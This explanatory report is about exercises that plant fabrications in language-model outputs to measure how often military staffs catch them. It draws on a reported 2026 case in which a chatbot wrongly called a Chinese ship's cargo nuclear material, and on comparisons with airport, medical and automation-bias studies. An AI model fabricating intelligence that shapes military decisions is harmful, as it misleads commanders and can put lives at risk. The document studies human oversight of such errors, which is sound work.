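# Measuring whether military staffs catch planted errors in AI outputs during exercises

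## What is a planted-error exercise, and why would a headquarters run one?

A planted-error exercise tests how well people catch errors in the output of a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot. Its designers deliberately put false statements into some of the model's outputs, record where each one is, and then measure how many the users catch and how long each catch takes. In the military version, the users are a staff, the officers and specialists who gather information, plan and write orders for a commander. The test takes place during an exercise or trial, where no real operation depends on the false text. Armed forces that let models draft their documents rely on people to catch the models' errors, and a planted-error exercise is a way to find out how often they do.

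### The ship report of 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

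Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest retelling of CNN's account, which rests entirely on unnamed sources. It says four sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air, while Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* attributes the boarding preparations to two sources. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and learned that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment.

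If they are right, the error got past several points where someone could have stopped it. It began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about this material. In most versions, including Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, the chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence and drew the false conclusion. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave the chatbot that mixture. The difference matters because an analyst who had assembled the evidence could have checked the answer against it immediately. If the chatbot assembled it, the analyst would have had to open each underlying item, and could have done so only if the chatbot listed them.

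The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Anyone who checked that draft against the manifest had another chance to see the mismatch. The error was harder to catch once the report was finished, because it looked like any other, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts that commanders treated it as accurate. A reviewer might have held it back before it went out, but TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on what verification the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. The recipients could also have asked for the evidence, or gone back to the command in Hawaii that supplied it. Somebody did eventually take a second look, but Ynetnews gives no reason for it, so it may have been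 a routine check that came late, or one officer with a doubt.

An official inquiry might change this account. According to Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), an Azerbaijani news item that cites CNN, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government departments, to investigate. Their letter also mentions a US strike in February on a school in Minab, Iran. CNN had reported that early findings on that strike pointed to outdated information in the target list. Outdated data is a different fault from information a chatbot made up, but a staff has to catch both.

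A headquarters can learn little about how good its own checking is from the ship case, which contains only one error and one late catch. One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many went unnoticed. A later audit helps only to the extent that the auditors are better at spotting errors than the staff were. Planting the errors solves this problem because the exercise designers know the total. If they plant 20 and the staff catch 13, the detection rate is 65 per cent. The designers also know when each false statement reached the staff, so they can tell whether it was caught at the analyst's desk or when aircraft were already in the air.

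Better models may shrink the problem, but they also make it harder to measure how well a staff catches errors without planting some. The Maritime Executive observes that recent frontier models invent things less often than older ones. Suppose a model makes a false statement in one output out of 200, and a staff reads 400 outputs during an exercise. The staff will meet about two real errors, which is too few to tell whether it catches nearly all errors or only half.

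### What a staff does, and where language models enter

A headquarters divides its staff into sections by function. For example, the intelligence section assesses the enemy, the logistics section works out fuel and ammunition needs, and the operations section turns the commander's decision into orders. Each section builds on the others' documents, so a wrong statement in the morning intelligence summary can reappear in the afternoon's plan as an established fact. By then, the officer reading it may not know where it came from.

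Language models fit easily into this kind of work. They learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets them summarise a stack of reports, answer questions about it, or turn rough notes into the fixed format of an order. The US military has adopted them fast. Hindustan Times reports that a strategy Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released in January 2026 called for giving leading American models to three million military and civilian personnel at all classification levels. The department later said that GenAI.mil, its generative AI service, had more than 1.3 million users within five months, according to TechRadar. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists agreements with several suppliers over the same months, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon.

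Rules for checking AI outputs have not kept up, according to officials who spoke to CNN. They said that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single set of rules for verifying what the tools produce. Some intelligence officials added that the technology puts analysts under pressure to publish quickly, and several sources thought younger analysts were more inclined to trust it. These are insiders' impressions that nobody has backed with measurements, which an exercise could provide.

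The errors at issue are fabrications, false statements that read just like true ones. People in the field often call them hallucinations. They arise because a model generates text that is plausible but not necessarily true. Connecting the model to a database gives it real material to work from, but it can still misread an item or join two unrelated ones. CNN's sources describe something like this in the ship case.

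An exercise has to distinguish between planted fabrications, unplanted errors, and clean outputs. A planted fabrication is a false statement that the designers deliberately put into an output after recording its location and the correct answer. An unplanted error is a mistake the model made, which the designers may not know about. A clean output is one the designers checked beforehand and found free of known errors. Without clean outputs, a staff could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. The answer key lists the planted fabrications, the true facts, where the staff can check them, and what counts as a catch.

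### Wargames, command-post exercises and test events

Armed forces already run several kinds of event in which a designer could plant errors, and the staff do different work in each.

In a wargame, players act as commanders or governments and make decisions in an imagined conflict, while an opposing team or umpires work out the consequences. The players talk and decide more than they write. They may read only a few documents in a session, which leaves room for only a few fabrications, but an observer can closely trace each one to the decision it affects.

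In a command-post exercise, headquarters staffs work through a simulated operation without troops in the field. They work at their own desks or in their own tents, follow their own procedures, and produce many summaries, plans and orders. People get tired and hand over to the next shift halfway through a problem. Of the three settings, this one is closest to the conditions in which the ship report was passed along. It is also expensive and happens only once, and the commander usually cares more about training the staff than about getting a clean measurement.

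A test event is a trial held to collect evidence about a system and its users, to help decide whether to buy or field the system. Testers can repeat a task with several crews, log what each user opens, and keep the software version fixed. But the setting is somewhat artificial, and users who know that someone is evaluating the tool may check it more carefully than they would on an ordinary night shift.

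In each setting a team called exercise control runs the scenario, feeds events to the players and can stop play. Much of what the players see arrives as injects, which are scripted events or messages that control sends at set times, such as a bridge collapse, an ally's withdrawal or a radio intercept. Control can script and time a planted fabrication in much the same way. But an ordinary inject is part of the scenario even when it is false. If a patrol misreports the number of enemy tanks, the staff handle it like any other bad report from the field. A planted fabrication instead appears in the output of the staff's own tool and contradicts something they can look up, such as a map, a manifest or yesterday's order.

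### The reliance drill

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest thing to a general blueprint. It starts from research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine does not report. According to the paper, studies have consistently found that people trust automated systems too much, particularly when the situation is complex or time is short. A headquarters at war faces both conditions. The ship case looks like an example of automation bias but doesn't prove it, because the analyst may have had no time to check, or no access to the material that would have exposed the mistake.

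Hunter and colleagues describe people as over-reliant on AI when they trust its advice even though they would make a better decision on their own. They define a reliance drill as an exercise that tests whether a person can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the drill measures only a small, tractable part of over-reliance.

Judging over-reliance requires comparing what a person did with the AI to what they would have done alone, which a drill does not observe. Following a model that normally gives better advice than its user is sensible, so organisers try to get around this problem by deliberately worsening the output until following it is a mistake. This works only if the user could have recognised the mistake. If no officer in the exercise had the documents to check a planted cargo error, officers would miss it, but that would not show how much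 they trusted the AI.

The proposal has five steps, which Hunter and colleagues illustrate with doctors who use a language model to draft emails to patients:

1. The organisation decides how to impair the AI. For the doctors this means adding a small but important medical mistake to a draft.
2. It assesses the risk. The email system could block sending while a drill is under way, and doctors could suspend drills when a message needs an immediate reply.
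3. It conducts the drill. Occasionally, perhaps once in every thousand emails, a doctor receives an impaired draft, and anyone who tries to send it gets a flag as potentially over-reliant.
4. It monitors collateral harm, above all the danger that doctors become too sceptical of a tool that is useful most of the time.
5. It corrects over-reliance, by telling the doctor at once about the mistake and, if many doctors fail, by offering a training course.

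An appendix applies the steps to a hypothetical military case. Command-and-control operators watch for hostile activity and respond to it, helped by an AI system that analyses satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance and alerts them to threats. The drill would use a broad range of errors, from slightly overstating a harmless signal to mistakes with potentially lethal results. Hunter and colleagues rule out running it in a real-world setting and ask for a dedicated training environment, where it could last long enough to reproduce the strain of sustained watchkeeping. The operators are supposed to find the errors by comparing the AI's conclusions with other available data. Investigators flag those who miss errors, especially obvious ones, and point people to mental health support at the debrief. If many operators fail in the same way, the procedure might need to change,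 for instance by adding a checklist for reviewing AI threat analyses.

This sketch leaves a headquarters with much to work out. Its operator watches a stream of alerts, whereas several people handle a staff document, and a miss by the drafter does little damage if the section head catches it soon afterwards. The rate of one in a thousand suits a hospital that can run drills for years, but at that rate many exercises lasting a few days would contain no fabrications. Designers of a staff exercise have to plant fabrications far more often, which increases the risk that the staff notice a pattern.

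Staffs can also rely on AI too little. Hunter and colleagues call users under-reliant when they fail to use AI advice that is better than their own judgment. In a headquarters, an under-reliant officer might spend an hour re-checking a sound fuel estimate while the convoy waits.

Hunter and colleagues offer a proposal. They report no experiment, in a hospital or a headquarters, although a second appendix outlines a randomised trial with medical students. They presented the work at a workshop of the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and the latest version, the fifth, dates from 28 November of that year.

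### Training, testing and research

An organisation can plant errors to train its people, to test a system together with its users, or to study why people miss errors. Hunter and colleagues touch on all three. Their fifth step corrects the individual, which is training. In the military case, the leadership uses the results to judge whether the danger of over-reliance outweighs the time the AI saves, which is closer to a test of the system in use. The proposed trial is research. These purposes call for conflicting designs, which makes it hard to serve them all in one exercise.

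A model's summary might give a bridge a load limit of 70 tonnes when the engineer survey in the exercise folder gives 40, and the staff might then route a tank column across it. An instructor who wants to train the staff should step in soon, show them the survey and let them work out how the wrong figure got past their checks. The instructor can also choose errors for what they teach, including some that the model in use would rarely make. How the staff later perform on new outputs is a better measure of the training than their score on the day.

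In a test of the system and its users, exercise control doesn't tell the staff about the bridge error until the end. Once the staff learn that someone is planting errors, they check harder than they normally would, so later catches are weaker evidence of how they ordinarily work. The test also needs to use the model version, staff procedures and workload that the headquarters will actually have, and fabrications that resemble the model's own mistakes. Someone should decide before the event what result would count against fielding the tool. The result applies to this model with this kind of staff, and a new model version or checking procedure can make it obsolete.

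Researchers can use these exercises to study causes, such as whether time pressure makes staffs miss more errors or whether a list of sources under each answer helps them catch more. They need comparable, randomly assigned groups that encounter the bridge error under conditions that differ in one respect. That takes many participants and usually a simpler task than running a division. A full headquarters, however large, is in some ways a single case, because its officers read each other's work and share one chief of staff.

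A headquarters can combine some purposes, for example by running a test for three days without revealing the planted errors, then using the ones staff missed as teaching material on the fourth. If it teaches first, it can't expect the same test results. The commander should also know beforehand which purpose the event serves, because people who agreed to a training drill may object when their misses appear in a procurement file.

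### What has been done in public

As of early October 2026, no armed force appears to have published results from a full staff exercise in which designers planted fabrications in a language model's outputs and scored how many the staff caught. A Marine Corps classroom exercise has used a related idea on a smaller scale. Otherwise, the public material on headquarters consists of proposals, such as the reliance drill, and press accounts of real errors, such as the ship report. Measured results do exist for planted errors in other professions and for wrong machine advice in experiments on military and command tasks. How far these results apply to a working headquarters is debatable.

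Armed forces may have run such exercises without publishing the results. They would have good reason to keep the scores secret, because an adversary could use them to learn what kind of false text staffs fail to catch.

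## What have planted errors shown about checkers in other professions?

Airports, medical journals and hospitals have planted errors to test how well people check. Software engineers also seed programs with known bugs, and companies send their own employees fake phishing emails. Published detection rates vary widely. Reviewers at one medical journal found about 30 per cent of the major flaws planted in a manuscript, while screeners at one European airport caught 88 per cent of the fake weapons in their X-ray images. The gap depends partly on how carefully people looked, but also on how obvious the planted errors were and what the designers counted as a catch.

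### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airport security officers, known as screeners, search X-ray images of baggage for bombs, guns and knives. They almost never see one, so an airport can't judge screeners by the number of real weapons they find. The rarity also makes the job harder, because people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. Many airports deal with both problems through threat image projection, or TIP, which regulators in many countries require. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe a common version:

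1. The system stores X-ray images of weapons and bombs, recorded in advance.
2. While a screener is working, the software selects a passenger's bag at random and adds one of the stored images to the X-ray picture of it. It sets the position and angle of the weapon, then adjusts the colour and brightness to match the objects around it.
3. The screener looks at the picture like any other and decides whether the bag might contain a threat.
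4. The screener gets feedback on their performance, which the job otherwise rarely provides.
5. The system records the response. The share of fake threats that a screener catches is their hit rate, the same measure as the detection rate in a staff exercise.

At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to take remedial training and pass a test in interpreting X-ray images before they return to work.

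In one year, the airport in the study displayed each threat image an average of about 376 times, which was enough to work out which weapons were hardest to see. A headquarters could hardly collect that much data, because a command-post exercise might use each planted fabrication only once.

But the hit rate is informative only if the fake threats look like real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues first interviewed nine screeners. Five said the software sometimes positioned a threat badly, so that a bomb seemed to cut through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle above a laptop. Four described pictures that had no visible editing faults but still made no sense, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. All nine said nothing outside the picture, such as a short delay or a noise from the computer, gave the fakes away.

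In the main study, 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images from their own airport. At least 12 people rated each image on seven-point scales, and the researchers counted a fault as present when the rounded average was five or more. They had included extra images that screeners had missed at work, and corrected the percentages for this. Artefacts, which are visible traces of the editing, appeared in 24 per cent of the images, 26 per cent showed an unrealistic scenario, and 34 per cent had at least one of these faults.

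When the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray, 65 per cent of the images had at least one of the faults, compared with 8 per cent when it used a bag or suitcase. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that a full bag has more positions in which a weapon looks natural. The same is probably true of text, where a wrong load limit is less conspicuous in a table of 40 bridges than in a two-line message.

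The airport's hit rate of 88 per cent probably overstates how well screeners find real threats, because a badly placed gun is easier to find than a well-hidden one. If the screeners caught every image in the unrealistic 34 per cent, they needed to catch only about 82 per cent of the others to reach 88 per cent overall. The unrealistic images may have raised the rate by less than those six percentage points, because screeners at work don't have the hour-long lesson on artefacts that the raters had just received. But even the realistic-looking images may be easier to find than real bombs, which attackers hide on purpose and screeners see so rarely that they may not know exactly what one looks like.

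Among the images of bags, threats that screeners had missed more often over the year also tended to look more realistic, which is some support for a link between realism and difficulty. The correlation between a threat's miss rate and its rating for an unrealistic scenario was modest, at −0.29.

People can also learn the wrong skill from recognisable fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might start searching for artefacts instead of weapons. Officers in a headquarters could similarly raise their scores without checking any better, by learning that planted fabrications always involve numbers or are written in a slightly different style from the model's other sentences.

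Even so, screeners who do well on TIP also tend to do well on a certification test of threat detection. Riz à Porta and colleagues therefore think the hit rate can be used to compare screeners, although it probably overstates how many real weapons they would catch. A headquarters that plants clumsy fabrications might likewise learn which of two checking procedures works better, but it couldn't use the score to predict how many of the model's own errors would reach the commander.

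Preparing complete pictures in advance and inspecting them for faults can avoid clumsy fakes, but this only works where screeners can't see the real bag, because the picture shows a different one. Similarly, the designers of a staff exercise can write outputs beforehand and check each one, but an officer who typed the question may notice that the answer doesn't quite fit.

### Flawed manuscripts sent to journal reviewers

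Journal reviewers do something closer to staff work, because they read a long document to find what is wrong with it. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, planted weaknesses in a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. They ran a randomised trial with 420 reviewers from the journal's database to test whether reviewers did better if they didn't know who the authors were, or if they had to sign their reports.

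Neither measure made a statistically significant difference to the number of weaknesses reviewers commented on. Godlee and colleagues received reports from 221 reviewers, or 53 per cent, who commented on an average of two weaknesses each, with group averages ranging from 1.7 to 2.1. Reviewers who didn't know the authors' identities had about half the odds of recommending rejection that other reviewers had. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio ran from 0.3 to 1.0, where 1.0 means no effect, so the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, people who notice the same number of problems can still reach different verdicts, and a staff exercise that records only what officers notice could miss whether they act on it.

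In a larger trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal, 607 reviewers received the same three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors inserted (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*). Two groups of reviewers had training and a third did not. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, reports that the papers were originally good enough to publish and that each had between 418 and 522 reviewers.

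Schroter and colleagues had two researchers independently count the major errors noted in each report, without knowing who had written it or which group the reviewer belonged to, and then averaged the two counts. Scoring a report this way takes more work than scoring a screener's decision, because a reviewer can hint at a problem or describe it in unexpected terms.

Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 29, 30 and 33 per cent. Training made little difference. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of those who rejected a paper identified this error, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not reject it.

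These numbers may be too low, because they count only the errors that reviewers wrote down, not all the errors they noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, made this point in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, responding to Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ. Smith had described putting eight errors into a paper and sending it to 300 reviewers, none of whom spotted more than five. Greenhalgh, who was one of the reviewers, had told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered a fuller list, but nobody asked for it. She thinks many other reviewers would have done the same.

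Her explanation is convincing for reviewers who rejected the paper, but less so for those who didn't. In the trial that Schroter and colleagues analysed, reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did. They hadn't dismissed the papers, so that can't be why they reported so few errors. Perhaps they noticed some of the errors and thought them tolerable, but if so, they still failed to warn the editor how serious the errors were. The low scores therefore probably reflect both incomplete lists and real misses.

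A headquarters could easily make the same scoring mistake. Suppose a model's summary contains five fabrications, and an officer finds one, throws the summary away and starts again from the original reports. The officer has protected the commander from all five but scores only 20 per cent.

### Wrong drugs and faulty radiotherapy plans

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a high-risk drug before the patient receives it, much as a headquarters might ask a second officer to check a draft. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses from intensive care and emergency departments to single or double checking in a simulation. Double checking caught more errors but still missed many.

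According to PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the scenario included a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. Double checking was better at catching both errors, but the advantage was smaller for the dose. A nurse can find a wrong vial by reading the label, but has to redo the calculation to find a wrong dose. If the second nurse only looks over the first nurse's arithmetic, both may accept the same mistake. Similarly, staff officers can compare a grid reference with a map in seconds, but to check a fuel estimate they need to know the distances, the vehicles and the assumptions behind it.

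The trial's main weakness is that it tested only a couple of errors in a simulation, where researchers can ensure the second check happens. Nurses on a ward face interruptions and sometimes have no colleague available. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, a record of a double check also doesn't guarantee that two people checked independently, because one nurse may simply have confirmed what the other told them. The wider evidence on double checking is limited too. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* identified only 13 studies in hospitals, just three of them randomised.

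People also skip checks in simulations. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, clinicians prepared and gave an opioid in a setting with eight planted hazards. They identified or avoided a median of six, but only 55 per cent spotted a documented allergy, and the same share spotted that the drug had the wrong strength or form. They completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list.

Checkers can catch far more planted errors when a checklist specifies what to verify. In a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues, listed in a table of studies published by ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, a second nurse used a checklist to look for drugs meant for a different patient. The nurses caught 15 per cent of these errors when the checklist did not mention patient identifiers and 80 per cent when it included an instruction to verify them. A headquarters that introduces a new checklist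 just for the exercise could therefore score much higher than it would using its normal procedures.

Medical physicists check longer documents. Before radiotherapy begins, they review a treatment plan that specifies where a machine will direct radiation and how much it will deliver. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, put 17 errors into six mock patient charts, choosing those that scored highest for frequency and severity in records of real incidents. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they normally would and detected the errors in 67 per cent of 113 opportunities (95 per cent confidence interval, 58 to 75 per cent). The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 113 results as independent even though they came from eight people.

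Detection rates varied widely by type of error. Physicists caught 92 per cent of mismatches between the planned and prescribed dose. They caught a wrong isocentre, the point where the radiation beams meet, 93 per cent of the time when the error was in a reference image, but only 38 per cent of the time when it was in the planning system. Nobody noticed when a plan used the wrong CT scan, although so few reviews included this error that the true detection rate could be as high as 39 per cent. Physicists may miss this error because a plan based on the wrong scan still looks consistent, so they have to go back to the source to see the problem. The use of a wrong cargo manifest in a well-written military plan would be difficult to catch for the same reason.

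The physicists also had far more errors to find than usual, with 17 in six charts. *Simulated error training for the physics plan and chart review* (2024), a report by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), notes that a physicist may check several plans before finding a significant problem, and presents simulated errors as a way to practise. A physicist who finds two mistakes in the first mock chart has good reason to check the second more carefully.

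*A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds* (Talcott, Lincoln, Kelly and colleagues, 2020) came closer to ordinary working conditions and is the nearest of these studies to a staff exercise. The researchers secretly inserted 20 plans with simulated errors into chart rounds, the weekly meetings at which a radiotherapy team reviews patients' plans. The team detected 55 per cent of the plans with clinically significant problems. If that means 11 out of 20, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 34 to 74 per cent, which is too wide to establish whether the meetings catch most errors or only a minority. Teams commonly hold these reviews during a patient's first week of treatment, so even the errors they catch may be found after the first doses of radiation.

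These two studies don't show that a physicist working alone catches more errors than a team. The planted errors were different, and the physicists had a whole chart to review, while the team had to work through the plans on a meeting's agenda.

### How staff work differs

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that a screener examines one picture and decides within seconds whether the bag might contain a threat. A screener who misses a fake gun in the picture has still looked at the evidence. A staff officer may receive a 12-page summary with hundreds of statements and has to decide which ones to check. A false statement about a ship's cargo can look normal on the page, and the evidence against it may be in another file. The officer may miss the error because they judged that evidence badly or because they never opened the file. Journal reviewers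 and physicists face more of this problem than screeners do, so their results are a better guide to what a headquarters should expect, though a headquarters could not simply adopt either group's figures.

The correct answer can also be harder to define outside baggage screening. A bag either contains a projected weapon or it doesn't, so each decision has one of four outcomes: a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct decision to let the bag through. The TIP hit rate uses only the hits and misses, so a screener who sent every bag for a search would score 100 per cent, although the long queue would soon make this obvious. Exercise designers can score an error in a bridge's load limit in much the same way. A claim that the enemy will probably attack along the eastern road is harder to score, because two competent officers may read the same reports differently. Manuscript reviewers had this trouble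 too, because one could see a fatal flaw where another saw an acceptable limitation. If designers plant only wrong numbers and names, they will get cleaner scores but learn little about whether a staff can catch a bad inference, such as the one the ship report of 2026 seems to have contained.

TIP scores one person, but a staff catches errors as a group. An analyst may miss a fabrication that a logistics officer would recognise, so the result depends partly on who receives the document. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, physicians were more likely to identify allergies, while nurses and healthcare assistants checked expiry dates more carefully. But adding readers can reduce checking if each assumes that someone else has done it.

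Errors also spread differently in a headquarters than in baggage screening. When a screener misses a fake gun, the test ends. In a headquarters, someone may catch a false cargo entry in an order while the commander still sees it on a briefing slide.

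## What have experiments with wrong machine advice found in military and command tasks?

People often follow wrong advice from a machine, even when they could see for themselves that it is wrong, though the rate varies widely. In an aircraft-identification task, West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time. Inexperienced radiologists normally rated four in five mammograms correctly, but only one in five when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong rating. In both experiments, the researchers decided beforehand when the machine would be wrong, much as the designers of a staff exercise would. In recent military trials of AI planning tools, the tools made their own mistakes, and there seems to be no published count of how many the users caught.

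### False cues in the cockpit

Aviation researchers studied this question early because airline crews already used computers to plan routes and monitor engines. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked airline pilots to reroute a flight around bad weather. With one version of the planning tool, pilots sketched their own routes and the computer worked out the consequences. With another, the computer also proposed a complete route. The researchers included a situation they knew the computer would handle badly because it ignored uncertainty in the forecast. Pilots who saw its proposal were more likely to choose a poor route than pilots who had to sketch their own.

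Layton and colleagues didn't need to write a false answer, because they could choose conditions in which the tool would fail by itself. An exercise designer could do the same with a language model, and the errors would be the model's own. But the model might answer correctly the next time, so the designer would have to save the wrong output and show it to every group.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down even though its other instruments showed nothing unusual. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. Officers who explain after an exercise why they believed a false report may also misremember what they saw, so a log of the files they opened is better evidence.

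A machine can also mislead people by failing to report something. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases. Most later experiments, including the military ones, test only incorrect advice, not omissions. A model's summary that omits an enemy battalion could do as much damage as one that includes a nonexistent battalion, but the omission gives officers no false sentence to notice.

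In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), participants had to decide quickly which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. Some had automation that only organised the relevant information, while others had automation that recommended an engagement. The automation was right in either 60 or 80 per cent of trials. When it was wrong, participants' accuracy fell further if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. A headquarters might therefore expect errors to do more harm when a model proposes a plan than when it sorts reports, although a model writing a summary does some of both, because it chooses what to emphasise.

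### Friendly or enemy aircraft?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment through an online survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as tail shape. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds.

In each real round, respondents had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly obscured aircraft and identify it as friendly or enemy. Most then received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could keep their first answer or change it. The survey software randomly varied whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right. This produced eight kinds of advice, four of them wrong.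 In a ninth condition, respondents received no advice and their first answer stood.

Recording people's answers before they see the AI's advice lets researchers separate the effect of the advice from ordinary mistakes. Someone who calls a friendly aircraft an enemy may have misread the picture. But if they first called it friendly and changed their mind after seeing the AI's advice, the advice probably misled them. Evaluators can't make this distinction if a staff exercise records only the final order.

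Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. Because the advice was right half the time, it contradicted about half of all first answers, however accurate the respondents were. If respondents rarely changed an answer that the advice supported, they changed their answer in nearly half of the rounds where the advice contradicted it.

Switching answers after advice was not necessarily a mistake, though. Respondents averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The 23 per cent also includes switches to both right and wrong answers, so it isn't the share of errors that people failed to catch.

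The same problem affects the study's main finding, about familiarity with AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined respondents' knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index, and estimated how likely people were to switch their answers after AI advice. The probability was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more have learned its limits. That would be a reason to watch officers who have just started using a model, but the estimates don't show whether the people who switched were wrong to do so.

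### The West Point comparison

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. To find out who was misled, they looked only at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

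Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Both percentages understate how often people follow wrong advice, because they also count rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and background and trust in AI. The predicted rates of following wrong advice were 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval, 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

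Even these figures probably understate the effect of wrong advice on people whose first answer is right. People whose first answer is wrong have no reason to switch when the advice agrees with them. The cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right and the public 52 per cent, which suggests that the public had far fewer correct first answers to change.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their results give some reason for doubt, because neither AI background nor trust in AI significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets may have been surer of their answers because they were better at the task. Adjusting for practice scores should account for some of this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups also took the survey three years apart, and the cadets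 earned a little course credit for completing it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that unwarranted distrust was far more common than unwarranted trust. This is hard to accept, because they seem to have counted cadets as rejecting good advice even when the cadets were already right, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis has 516. It should have had about half as many if it had included only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet.

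Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. A staff that hears an enthusiastic briefing about a new model before an exercise might therefore check it less than a staff that hears about its faults.

### When the advice comes first

The aircraft experiments made people commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Headquarters usually adopt language models to avoid working out that first answer, so an officer often reads the model's draft before forming a view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. Officers who start from a draft might therefore follow wrong advice more often than the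 cadets' low rate suggests.

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested whether knowing the situation helps people work with AI advice. In each of two experiments, 90 people recruited online played a spacecraft commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. In each of ten tasks, with no time limit, they judged a proposed landing path, saw the AI's opinion and then made a final decision. The AI's answers were fixed beforehand. Its judgement of the landing path was always right in the first experiment and right 60 per cent of the time in the second, where it failed under a particular condition that participants didn't know about.

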